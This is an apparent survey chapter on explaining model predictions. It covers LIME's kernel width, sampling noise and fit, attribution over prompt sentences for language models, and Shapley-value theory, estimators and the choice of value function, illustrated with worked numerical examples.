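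Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, tested the effect of the kernel width on a real dataset, German credit, which describes 1,000 loan applicants by 20 features. They trained a random forest on 80% of the applicants and calculated LIME coefficients for the rest twice, first with the median distance between applicants as the kernel width and then with half of it. One coefficient in five changed sign, so the same fact about an applicant counted in favour of the loan in one explanation and against it in the other. Some of these changes may be sampling noise in coefficients close to zero, because LIME draws new samples on every run. But as Amoukou and Brunel point out, there is no obvious way to choose between the two widths, because nobody knows the true local importance of a feature in a real application.

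### Sampling noise, poor fit and unsuitable features

A LIME explanation can be misleading for three different reasons, and the usual checks detect only two of them.

**Sampling noise** comes from the random masks. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weights to make LIME fairly robust to this noise, but several later studies found that repeated runs on the same input gave different explanations. Taking more samples reduces the error slowly. In Garreau and von Luxburg's analysis, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many model calls.

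Running LIME several times with the same settings and comparing the lists of scores reveals this noise. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses the average cosine similarity between pairs of runs, which ignores the overall size of the scores but reacts to changes in their proportions. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) uses rank correlation, which reacts only to changes in their order. A handful of runs may not be enough. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that the number of runs hardly affected its stability measure for LIME, except that five runs made the features of one dataset look easier to tell apart than they were.

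**A poor linear fit** remains however many samples LIME draws. The fit by hand used every possible mask, so it contains no sampling noise at all, and it is still off by up to 4/9. The standard measure is the local R²:

R² = 1 − (surrogate's squared errors) / (squared errors of the best constant)

An R² of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the model's outputs on the samples perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than a constant. In the fit worked by hand, the weighted squared errors are 1/9 for the surrogate and 2/9 for the best constant, so R² is 0.5. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos calculate R² without the weights, which would give 0.59 for the same surrogate, so R² values from different papers may not be comparable.

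R² also depends on the kernel width. In the example, it rises to 0.67 at unlimited width and falls to 0.04 at a width of 0.5, where the surrogate is almost exact at the input. Choosing the width that maximises R² would therefore give the least local explanation. Measuring R² on samples not used in the fit is also important, because a surrogate with many coefficients and few samples can closely match the samples it was fitted to by chance.

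LIME can give the same scores on every run and still fit the model poorly. The fit by hand does this, with an R² of only 0.5. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which applies LIME to buildings' energy systems, nevertheless takes near-identical repeated runs as a sign that the linear approximation works well. It is safer to infer a poor fit from unstable scores. In the same project, explanations of a neural network's energy predictions varied more for cases near the boundaries between building types, where one would expect a straight line to fit badly.

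**An unsuitable representation** cannot express what the model has learned. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The model relies on the colour of the whole picture, which no choice of patches can represent. Checking the surrogate's fit and its stability across runs may not reveal the problem. If each grey patch lowers the "retro" probability a little, a surrogate could fit the outputs well and give the patches the same scores on every run, without showing that colour is the reason. Scanned documents have a milder version of this problem, since patches of similar pixels may not match the words, lines or table cells that a reader would want scores for.

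There are many proposed remedies. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, survey more than 40 variants of LIME and sort them by the problem they address and the step they change. A few examples show the range:

| Problem | Do more samples help? | How to detect it | Some remedies in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | yes | repeated runs | S-LIME estimates how many samples a stable result needs; BayLIME combines the samples with prior knowledge; DLIME replaces random samples with similar cases from the training data |
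| Poor linear fit | no | R² on new samples | QLIME fits a quadratic surrogate; LIMEtree fits regression trees; OptiLIME searches for a width that balances fit against stability |
| Unsuitable representation | no | no standard test; ask whether the features could express the suspected reason | DSEG-LIME cuts images into more meaningful segments with a large segmentation model; audioLIME splits a recording into voices and instruments |

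Each remedy has a drawback. BayLIME's scores are biased if the prior knowledge is wrong. DLIME gives the same scores on every run, but the error that caused the variation may remain. A more flexible surrogate fits better but is harder to read. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos fine-tune a decision tree like a neural network and use it as the surrogate. On several tabular datasets, it followed the explained models more closely than LIME's usual surrogates. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* also reports lower errors for a non-linear surrogate. However, a tree naturally produces a set of rules, and converting those rules into one number per feature discards some of what made the tree fit better.

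It is hard to say which variant is best. Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of them, and many papers that propose a variant compare it only with the original LIME. Papers that include another variant often use S-LIME or BayLIME because code for both is available.

### Surrogates for language models

The same approach can show which parts of a prompt led a language model to its answer. The features are then usually sentences, and the explained output is the probability that the model would write the same answer again. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to answers based on supplied documents. It removes a random set of sentences, runs the model on what is left and records the probability p of the original answer. Because p must be between 0 and 1 but a linear model's output can be any number, ContextCite converts p to log-odds, log(p/(1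 − p)), before fitting a linear surrogate with the Lasso.

In one example, the context had 98 sentences and ContextCite used only 32 model calls. Ordinary least squares could not determine 98 coefficients and an intercept from 32 results. The Lasso can estimate them approximately if few of the sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this was usually the case. Even in long contexts, only a small number of sentences changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more when removed. In the example, two sentences about the weather in Antarctica accounted for most of the answer. Removing both had about the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing each alone, so a linear surrogate fitted well.

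Unlike LIME, ContextCite has no kernel. It keeps each sentence with probability one half, so with 98 sentences almost every mask keeps between 35 and 63 of them. A sentence's score is therefore its average effect when about half of the context is missing. This can differ from the effect of deleting that sentence from the full prompt, for example when two sentences state the same fact and either is enough for the answer, as in min(1, x₁ + x₂).

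The scores can still be useful. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in documents to take over the model's answer, an attack known as prompt injection. ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score of any source in more than 95% of cases.

Cost is the main constraint, since every mask requires another run of a large model. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces the sources of an agent's actions through long conversations, used ContextCite at 64 runs per explanation, compared with one for methods based on attention weights. These weights set how strongly each earlier token feeds into the next step of the computation. Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the number of runs:

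- **Fewer and larger features.** Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, start with large pieces of text and then move to smaller ones, using methods whose number of calls grows only in proportion to the number of pieces. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies LIME, with its kernel, to prompts of about 15 to 24 sentences.
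- **A cheaper model.** *RoPE-LIME* (2026) takes text written by a closed model and uses a smaller open model to calculate how likely that text is under each mask. This avoids repeated calls to the closed model, but the scores then describe how the small model depends on the prompt. The closed model may depend on it differently.
- **A surrogate that works for every prompt.** Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn once how to predict the effect of removing text from the model's attention weights. Training takes about 64,000 runs. Each explanation afterwards costs less than half a run, so compared with ContextCite at 32 runs, the method pays off after about 2,000 explanations. Its scores were about as accurate as those of surrogates fitted separately to each prompt.

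All of these still assume that the effects of separate pieces of text add up. This assumption can fail, as in "not good", where the effect of "good" depends on whether "not" is present. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters on film reviews, two question-answering datasets and captioned images. It fitted Lasso surrogates to increasing numbers of masks, from about 4,000 to 16,000 for a 256-word review, and measured R² on 1,000 new masks per input. R² levelled off, as one would expect once the sampling noise has gone and the poor linear fit remains. A surrogate that included interactions between features kept improving, and its R² was about 15% to 25% higher.

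SPEX, an earlier method for finding interactions, needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 features. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many. Important interactions between several words tend to come with important interactions between fewer of the same words, so ProxySPEX can build up its search from small groups. Among methods that give a single score per feature, *SPEX* (2025) found that LIME and the Banzhaf value were the most faithful. The Banzhaf value is a feature's average effect over all coalitions of the other features, with each coalition weighted equally. The fit by hand gives the same value at unlimited width.

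Deleting words also produces broken sentences of a kind that may not appear in the model's training data. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to fill the gaps with fluent text, and reports scores 34% to 135% better than standard LIME's on its main measure of accuracy.

Leave-one-out scores can be estimated without fitting a surrogate or calling the model once per token. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that fitted surrogates have no formal guarantee of accuracy for modern models and can fail when pieces of text interact. With 99% probability, their algorithm estimates the leave-one-out scores of all tokens to within an error proportional to ε. The number of model calls grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε and does not depend on the length of the prompt. The guarantee holds only if the joint effects of weakening several tokens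 at once shrink quickly as the number of tokens grows, and their measurements on Llama 3.2 1B were consistent with this condition. Unlike LIME, the algorithm needs derivatives from inside the model.

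## Shapley-value attribution: dividing the prediction among the features

Shapley-value attribution starts with rules that a fair division of the prediction should satisfy, and uses the only scores that satisfy them all. LIME's scores, by contrast, depend on settings such as the kernel width. Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because they require the model's output for every combination of present and absent features.

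### The game

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a value function v, which gives the payoff each coalition of players can earn. In attribution, the players are the features of one input, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The simplest value function replaces the absent features with values from a reference input. Its value is then the prediction when every feature is present and the model's output on the reference input when none are. The Shapley value divides the difference between these two outputs among the features.

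Suppose a model with three features, A, B and C, gives these outputs:

| Features present | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output v | 10 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 60 |

The prediction is 60 and the reference output is 10, so there are 50 units to divide. How much of this is due to A? Adding A raises the output by 20 if B is absent and by 40 if B is present. The Shapley value deals with this by adding the features one at a time in every possible order and averaging the changes:

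| Order of joining | Change when A joins | Change when B joins | Change when C joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| **Average** | **30** | **20** | **0** |

The attributions are 30, 20 and 0, which add up to 50. The changes in each row also add up to 50, so completeness holds for each order as well as for the average.

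Many orders put the same features ahead of A, so the usual formula groups them by coalition. For a model with n features,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For A, this share is 1/3 with the empty coalition, 1/6 with B alone, 1/6 with C alone, and 1/3 with B and C together. A's attribution is therefore 20/3 + 40/6 + 20/6 + 40/3 = 30, as before.

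Leave-one-out scores for the same model are 40, 30 and 0. They add up to 70 because A and B each get full credit for the 20 units they produce only when both are present. Measuring each feature alone gives 20, 10 and 0, which leaves out the joint effect.

### The axioms

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of dividing the total satisfies four rules, or axioms:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the prediction minus the reference output.
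- **Symmetry:** two features that change every coalition's output by the same amount get the same attribution.
- **Null player:** a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if one value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

The three-feature example illustrates the proof, which Sarpong and Commey sketch. After subtracting the reference output of 10, the table is the sum of three pieces: 20 units whenever A is present, 10 whenever B is present, and 20 whenever both are. In the first piece, B and C are null players, so completeness gives all 20 units to A. The second piece likewise gives 10 to B. In the third, C is a null player and A and B are interchangeable, so they get 10 each. Additivity then gives totals of 30, 20 and 0 for A, B and C. Every value function splits into such pieces in exactly one way, so the axioms determine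 the attributions in every game.

Unlike the Shapley value, the Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally. Both split a joint effect of two features in half. But if an effect needs three features, the Shapley value gives each a third, while the Banzhaf value gives each a quarter and leaves the last quarter unassigned.

Peyton Young found another set of axioms in 1985. As *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* explains, Young kept completeness and symmetry but replaced the other two with monotonicity, which later papers call consistency. If the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, the feature's attribution must not fall. For example, if the output for A and B together rose from 60 to 70, with or without C, A's attribution would rise from 30 to 35.

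Some common methods break the rule that a feature's score should not fall when its true impact rises. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed that popular importance scores for tree models can break it.

### The SHAP theorem and the Shapley kernel

Lundberg and Lee connected these results to surrogates such as LIME's. They call the form shared by the six methods they compared *additive feature attribution*, and write it as

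g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φₙz′ₙ

where z′ is a mask and φ₀ is a constant. They then require three properties. Local accuracy is another name for completeness. Missingness says that a feature already absent from the explained input gets zero. The third property is consistency. Their theorem states that for a given value function, only the Shapley values satisfy all three, so any other method of this form must violate local accuracy or consistency.

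The theorem is slightly too strong as stated. Lundberg and Lee treat symmetry as redundant, but a method that always adds the features in the same fixed order has all three properties. In the example, the order A, B, C gives 20, 30 and 0. These numbers add up to 50, and a feature's number can't fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before. Symmetry rules such methods out, so uniqueness depends on it.

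The second theorem in the paper shows how to get Shapley values from LIME's regression. It drops the penalty on large coefficients and replaces LIME's kernel with the Shapley kernel:

π(z′) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

Here k is the number of features the mask keeps, and C(n, k) is the number of masks that keep k features. The weight is infinite for the empty mask and the full mask, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on both, which ensures completeness.

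In the three-feature example, the six other masks all have a weight of 1/3. The regression therefore finds the three numbers that add up to 50 and have the smallest total squared error on those masks, which are again 30, 20 and 0. The surrogate is exact for C alone and for A and B together, but 10 units too high for the other four masks. For instance, it predicts 40 for A alone, where the model gives 30.

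The Shapley kernel is not local in LIME's sense, because it gives a mask that keeps one feature the same weight as a mask that removes one. It gives the least weight to masks that keep about half the features. With ten features, a mask that keeps one has 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five. The choice of kernel can matter a lot. For a decision tree with ten features, *An unexpected unity* found that LIME's kernel reversed the direction of some effects.

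The link between Shapley values and regression was partly known before Lundberg and Lee's paper. Several works in game theory had already fitted additive models to games, and some had found the weights that yield Shapley values, according to *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020). Lundberg and Lee note that they discovered a parallel result from 1988 while preparing their paper.

### What the theorem leaves open

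For a given value function v, the theorem specifies how to divide the outputs of the coalitions, but not how to calculate the output when a feature is absent, which becomes difficult when features are correlated. Two people can therefore use different value functions and get different attributions for the same prediction, with both attributions satisfying every axiom.

A linear model shows this most simply. Take f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, and let v fill in absent features with values drawn from a reference dataset. Adding feature i then changes the average output by the same amount whatever the coalition, so there is nothing to average over orders:

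φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ])

E[xᵢ] is the feature's average in the reference data. Suppose a model prices a house at $50,000 plus $2,000 per square metre of floor area, and the house has 120 square metres. If the average house in the reference data has 100 square metres, floor area contributes +$40,000. If the reference data come from a suburb where the average is 150 square metres, floor area contributes −$60,000.

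The constant φ₀ also depends on the reference data. It has to be the average prediction, $250,000 in the first case, so that adding 40,000 gives the predicted price of $290,000. Lundberg and Lee give b as the constant for linear models. That would make the total 50,000 + 40,000 = $90,000, so it is a mistake unless the features' averages, each multiplied by its weight, add up to zero.

### Estimating the values

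With n features, there are 2ⁿ coalitions, and exact calculation needs an output for each one. That means 1,024 outputs for 10 features, about a million for 20, and more than a billion for 30. If v averages over 100 reference cases, each output takes 100 model calls. Exact calculation for an arbitrary model is therefore impractical beyond about 20 features, so most software estimates Shapley values from a sample of coalitions.

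**Permutation sampling** draws random orders of the features, adds them one by one in each order, and averages the change in the prediction that each feature causes. In the example, a random order gives A 20 or 40 with equal probability, so a single order is off by 10. After 100 orders, the typical error is about 1. The estimate is unbiased, but its error shrinks as slowly as LIME's sampling noise.

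**KernelSHAP** samples masks instead, with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel, and solves the regression on the sample. Every model call helps estimate all the attributions. For one prediction about a person's income, Covert and Lee ran KernelSHAP 250 times and compared the results with the true values. Almost all of the error was variance from the random choice of masks, and the bias was negligible. They also built a provably unbiased version, but its variance was so much higher that it needed 24 to about 1,270 times as many samples on their four datasets.

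The variance of KernelSHAP's estimates fell in inverse proportion to the number of samples, so users can forecast how many samples they need to explain a prediction. Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation is below about 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. They also suggest **paired sampling**, which matches every sampled mask with one that keeps exactly the features the first removes. Paired sampling made KernelSHAP nine times as fast on average.

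Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain why pairing works so well in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. In the Shapley formula, the outputs of a coalition and its opposite always appear with equal weights and opposite signs, so only the difference between them matters. For example, adding 1,000 to the outputs for both "A" and "B, C" would not change any of the three attributions. A paired sample cancels this shared part of v, which adds noise to estimates from unpaired samples.

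Musco and Witter (2024) improved the estimates further by changing which masks to sample. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, they note that KernelSHAP samples very small and very large coalitions too often. Their method, Leverage SHAP, first draws a coalition size, with every size equally likely, and then a random coalition of that size. On average over eight datasets, its error was about half that of the optimised KernelSHAP in the SHAP library. They also prove that a number of model calls roughly proportional to n log n is enough for the sampled regression to fit v almost as well as the exact one. The error in the attributions also depends on how closely an additive surrogate can fit v, so strong interactions between features make estimation harder.

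More recent estimators first learn an approximation of v that includes interactions. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) fits a set of decision trees to the sampled outputs, calculates the trees' Shapley values and then corrects them for the trees' errors. At 40 samples per feature, its average error was up to 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. Fumagalli and colleagues use trees only to find the important interactions, and then run a regression on the part of v that affects the Shapley values. They call this method OddSHAP and compared it with ten others, allowing about 100 model calls per feature. The table shows how many times smaller the mean squared error was than with permutation sampling:

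| Explained model | Features | Model calls | Leverage SHAP | Regression-adjusted | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (DistilBERT) | 14 | 1,440 | 8 | 20 | 13 |
| Cancer data | 30 | 2,281 | 3.4 | 0.4 | 26 |
| Health survey (NHANES) | 79 | 5,864 | 5.6 | 15 | 60 |
| Crime data | 101 | 11,126 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 21 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over all eight test cases, although the regression-adjusted method did better on the text classifier. On the cancer data, the regression-adjusted method was less accurate than plain permutation sampling. OddSHAP's advantage appears at larger budgets like these because it needs enough samples to find the interactions.

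Researchers need the true Shapley values to measure an estimator's error. When there are many features, they often use tree models because exact methods exist for them. Estimators built from trees could have an unfair advantage in such tests. *Verified SHAP* (2026) reduces this problem by calculating exact Shapley values for neural networks on datasets where this was previously infeasible. On these networks, Leverage SHAP again beat KernelSHAP, but the tree-based estimator's performance varied widely between datasets.

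### Exact values for trees

Tree ensembles such as random forests and XGBoost models average or add up the outputs of many decision trees. Shapley values are additive, so the ensemble's attributions are the averages or sums of the trees' attributions. Each tree's output is a sum over its leaves, and each leaf's contribution depends only on the features that the tree tests on the path to that leaf. In a tree six levels deep, each leaf therefore defines a game in which at most six features are relevant players, however many features the dataset has.

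TreeSHAP (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) uses this structure to calculate exact values without listing the coalitions. Its running time per prediction grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. In the most common version, when a tree tests an absent feature, the calculation follows both branches and weights them by their shares of the training data. The values are exact for the v that this weighting defines. A second version uses a reference dataset, and was much slower until *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) reduced its running time to linear.

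*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) speeds up the common version by writing the Shapley value as an average over a probability p. Suppose that when a feature joins, each of the others is already present with probability p. In the three-feature example, A then adds 20 + 20p on average. This is 20 at p = 0, where A joins alone, and 40 at p = 1, which is the leave-one-out score. At p = 1/2, it is the Banzhaf value. The average over all values of p from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value, 30.

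For a tree, the corresponding expression is a polynomial in p, so a few well-chosen values of p are enough to calculate the average. Wettenstein and colleagues found that eight values gave results as precise as the computer's number format allows. On 12 XGBoost models, their method was 1.06 to 10.6 times as fast as TreeSHAP on an ordinary processor. For 1,000 predictions of an image classifier with 10,000 trees, it cut the time from 52 seconds to under 6. It also remained accurate in very deep trees, whereas rounding errors in TreeSHAP broke completeness beyond a depth of 32. XGBoost's developers have merged the processor version into the library.

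*QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports even larger speedups on text classifiers with trees up to 100 levels deep, where its method ran 15 to 30 times as fast as the SHAP library. So computing time is rarely a reason to use estimates instead of exact Shapley values for tree models.

### Whether the axioms suit explanations

Calculating Shapley values faster does not help if they are the wrong quantity. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) accept the mathematics but argue that the axioms lack a clear meaning for explanations.

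They first question additivity. The sum of two games often has no particular meaning, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls the axiom "mathematically convenient". Without additivity, other divisions satisfy the remaining axioms. One gives null players zero and splits the total equally among the rest, so A and B in the example would get 25 each.

Kumar and colleagues concede that an equal split would be useless for a linear model, because it would hide all the differences between the features. But they argue that Shapley values can be just as uninformative for other models. Suppose the model multiplies d independent features, each with an average of zero. If any feature is absent, the value function v is zero, so every feature gets an equal share of the prediction, f(x)/d, whatever its value. At the input (10, 0.1, 2), the output is 2 and each feature gets 2/3.

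There are some good replies to this objection. Young's theorem does not use additivity, so someone who rejects the Shapley value on these grounds also has to reject consistency, symmetry or completeness. Additivity also has a clear meaning for some models, such as a random forest, whose output is an average of its trees' outputs. And equal scores are reasonable for the product if they measure contributions, since removing any one factor makes the output zero. They would be wrong as sensitivities, because the gradient at that input is 0.2, 20 and 1, so a small change to the second feature changes the output most. The example is therefore a good argument against using Shapley values to decide which feature to change, but a weaker one against using them to divide a prediction.

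Averaging over coalitions is harder to defend. Each change v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) measures what feature i adds to one coalition S. People who ask for an explanation usually have a specific comparison in mind, and Kumar and colleagues doubt that an average over all possible comparisons is a sensible summary. In their example, beetles grow long wings if the temperature is right and they have at least one of two mutations. When people explain why a beetle has long wings rather than normal ones, they tend to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is.

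The Shapley values in this example depend on how many mutations the beetle has. If it has both, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6, which matches the preference for the necessary cause. If it has only one, the temperature and that mutation get 1/2 each, so the temperature no longer gets the larger share. The objection is right that the Shapley value does not track what people find explanatory, even though the two sometimes agree.

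One response is to specify the comparison being explained. Merrick and Taly proposed in 2019 that the attributions together explain why the output is f(x) rather than f(r), where r is a chosen reference input. This gives the total a clear meaning, but each feature's share is still an average over many coalitions. Another response is to average over fewer of the orders in which features can join. Frye, Feige and Rowat's asymmetric Shapley values, from 2019, can require causes to join before their effects. This gives up symmetry, and Kumar and colleagues object that the result then depends on how much causal knowledge the user supplies.

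The regression provides a third defence of averaging over coalitions. As Fumagalli and colleagues describe it, among the additive functions that satisfy completeness, the Shapley values give the one closest to v, measured with the Shapley kernel. By this measure, the average is the best summary of v that uses one number per feature, but it may still be a poor one. In the three-feature example, it is off by 10 units for four of the eight coalitions, and a reader can't tell this from the scores 30, 20 and 0.

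The averaging can even give zero attribution to a feature that affects the prediction. For example, a model with two yes-or-no features might output 1 if both are "yes", 3 if both are "no", and 0 otherwise. Suppose v averages over the four equally likely inputs, and we want to explain the prediction when both features are "yes". Adding either feature first lowers the expected output from 1 to 0.5, and adding it second raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. The two changes cancel, so both features get zero, although switching either one to "no" would change the output from 1 to 0.

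*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can give a score of zero to a feature that is relevant to the prediction and a non-zero score to an irrelevant one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that this happens partly because the formula counts coalitions that an explanation should leave out, and concludes that the whole approach is "fundamentally flawed". This conclusion goes too far if the aim is to divide the difference between the prediction and the average output. In the example, that difference is zero, so the attributions have to sum to zero. But the result does show that an attribution of zero is not evidence that the model ignores a feature.

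### Words and passages as players

To apply Shapley values to a language model, the user has to choose the players, the output and how to handle absent text. The players can be tokens, words, sentences or whole documents. A common setup fixes the answer the model gave to the full prompt and defines v(S) as the log probability of that answer when the prompt contains only the pieces in S, in their original positions. The Shapley formula averages over the orders in which pieces can be added, but this doesn't change their order in the text.

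The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so by additivity the attributions for the whole answer are the sums of those for its tokens. A user can therefore see which passages account for one word of the answer without running the model again. This does not work with plain probabilities, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

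The choice of players affects the attributions. If an answer requires all three of a set of sentences, each gets a third of the credit. If the user groups two of them into one passage, that passage and the third sentence each get half, although neither the model nor the prompt has changed. Repeating information reduces the credit each copy gets. When two documents state the same fact and either is enough, each gets half. With ten copies, each gets a tenth, so a single document of minor importance could rank above all of them.

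The number of model runs needed also depends on the size of the pieces. A prompt split into ten passages needs 1,024 runs for exact Shapley values. At about 100 runs per player, the number Fumagalli and colleagues used, 20 passages need about 2,000 runs and 1,000 separate tokens need about 100,000. ContextCite uses far fewer runs, but its scores are not Shapley values.

*TokenShapley* (2025) avoids repeated runs of the language model by computing attributions for a simpler model instead. This is a nearest-neighbour model, which predicts each token of the answer from the most similar stored examples. Exact Shapley values take far less computation for such a model, so *TokenShapley* can score individual context tokens without random sampling. But the attributions are exact only for the simpler model and, as with RoPE-LIME's substitute model, may not hold for the original.

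*Shapley in Context* (2026) applies Shapley values with a fixed reference input to language models that make predictions from financial text. It argues that the attributions preserve rules that people in finance would expect, mainly forms of monotonicity, and that they allow the same feature to be compared across models. This partly answers Kumar and colleagues by tying the axioms to what a particular group of users needs to know. The paper lists the amount of computation required as a notable limitation.

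## What it means to remove a feature

Most models can't run with an input missing, so LIME and Shapley-value methods need a substitute value for each absent feature. Integrated Gradients needs a reference input as the start of its straight path to the actual input. The plain gradient needs neither because it doesn't remove features. According to Sarpong and Commey, the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution.

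### Stand-ins for an absent feature

These are the usual choices:

| Stand-in | Example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | a black pixel, an all-zero embedding | zero may carry meaning, as black does for a black ball |
| Mean | the average floor area | the average of every column may describe no real house |
| Blurred or grey patch | a photograph with the dog's head greyed out | the model may never have seen such patches |
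| Draw from the data | the floor area of a randomly chosen house | the drawn value may clash with the features that were kept |
| Draw conditional on the kept features | the floor area of a random house with the same number of bedrooms | someone has to estimate which values go together |

The first three give a single reference input. The last two give a distribution, and the method averages the model's output over many draws.

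A single reference input lets the user choose the comparison. Suppose a bank refuses a loan and the applicant wants to know what they can do about it. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) suggests a reference that matches the applicant on everything they can't change, such as age. Age then gets a score of zero, and all the credit goes to features within the applicant's control. But someone has to pick the reference, and often no choice is clearly best.

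### One prediction, two reference inputs

A small example shows how much depends on this choice. A model calculates the volume of a box with a square base from its side s and height h, so f = s²h. For a box with side 2 and height 3, the output is 12. The reference could be no box, with s = 0 and h = 0, or a typical box with side 1 and height 4, which has a volume of 4.

With the typical box as the reference, changing the side first raises the output from 4 to 16, and changing the height then lowers it to 12. In the other order, the height lowers the output from 4 to 3 and the side raises it to 12. The Shapley values are the averages, (12 + 9)/2 = 10.5 for the side and (−4 − 1)/2 = −2.5 for the height. Integrated Gradients changes both measurements together along a straight line and gets nearly the same result:

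| Reference input | Total to divide | Integrated Gradients: side, height | Shapley values: side, height |
|---|---|---|---|
| No box (0, 0) | 12 | 8, 4 | 6, 6 |
| Typical box (1, 4) | 8 | 10.3, −2.3 | 10.5, −2.5 |

The height's score is positive in the first row and negative in the second. Both signs are correct, because the height of 3 is above the first row's reference height of 0 but below the second row's 4. Changing the reference moves the height's score by 6.3 with Integrated Gradients and 8.5 with Shapley values, whereas changing the method moves it by at most 2.

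Averaging over several references doesn't remove the problem. If the reference data consisted of these two cases in equal numbers, the height's Shapley value would be 1.75, the average of 6 and −2.5. A reader who saw only 1.75 wouldn't know that it combines a large positive score and a negative one.

### Interventional and conditional value functions

When features are correlated, there are two ways to draw the missing values from the data. Let x_S be the actual values of the features in coalition S:

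- **Interventional:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The other features take their values from randomly chosen cases, whatever x_S is.
- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The other features take values from cases that share x_S.

Suppose the explanation keeps "eight bedrooms" and drops floor area. The interventional version replaces the floor area with values from all homes, including studio flats. The conditional version uses only values from eight-bedroom homes. The two versions agree if the features are independent. The first is also called "marginal" or "off-manifold", and the second "observational" or "on-manifold".

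The difference already appears with a model that ignores one of its features. Let f(x) = x₁, let both features follow a standard normal distribution with correlation ρ, and explain the prediction at (1, 1). The average of x₁ among cases with x₂ = 1 is ρ, which is the only place where the two value functions differ:

| Features present | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
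| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | ρ |
| both | 1 | 1 |

With the interventional v, x₂ never changes the output, so the Shapley values are (1, 0). With the conditional v, x₂ adds ρ if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so the Shapley values are (1 − ρ/2, ρ/2). When the correlation ρ is 0.8, x₂ gets 40% of the credit even though the model never uses it.

This doesn't violate the null player axiom. As Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, the axiom concerns features that have no effect on v, and x₂ does affect the conditional v. But users probably care more about whether a feature affects f. Sundararajan and Najmi's separate Dummy axiom covers this by requiring zero attribution for any feature the model doesn't use, and conditional removal violates it.

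### The dispute

Janzing and colleagues argue for interventional removal. They distinguish the real properties of a person or object from the numbers entered into a program. A clerk can type a different income into a loan program without changing the applicant's age or savings, so an explanation of the program should change one input and leave the distribution of the others unchanged. The only causal assumption this requires is that the inputs cause the output.

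Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but approximated them as if the features were independent because that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues conclude that the approximation is itself the right quantity, and that bringing it closer to the conditional expectations makes it worse.

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) treat the conditional value function as the target and the assumption that features are independent as a source of error. Their remedies range from assuming that the features are jointly normal to giving more weight to training cases that resemble the explained case on the kept features. In a simulation with ten features, their best method cut the average error from 1.18 to 0.20. To explain a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank transactions, they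 sorted the features into 12 groups. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their method lowered it most under ordinary KernelSHAP.

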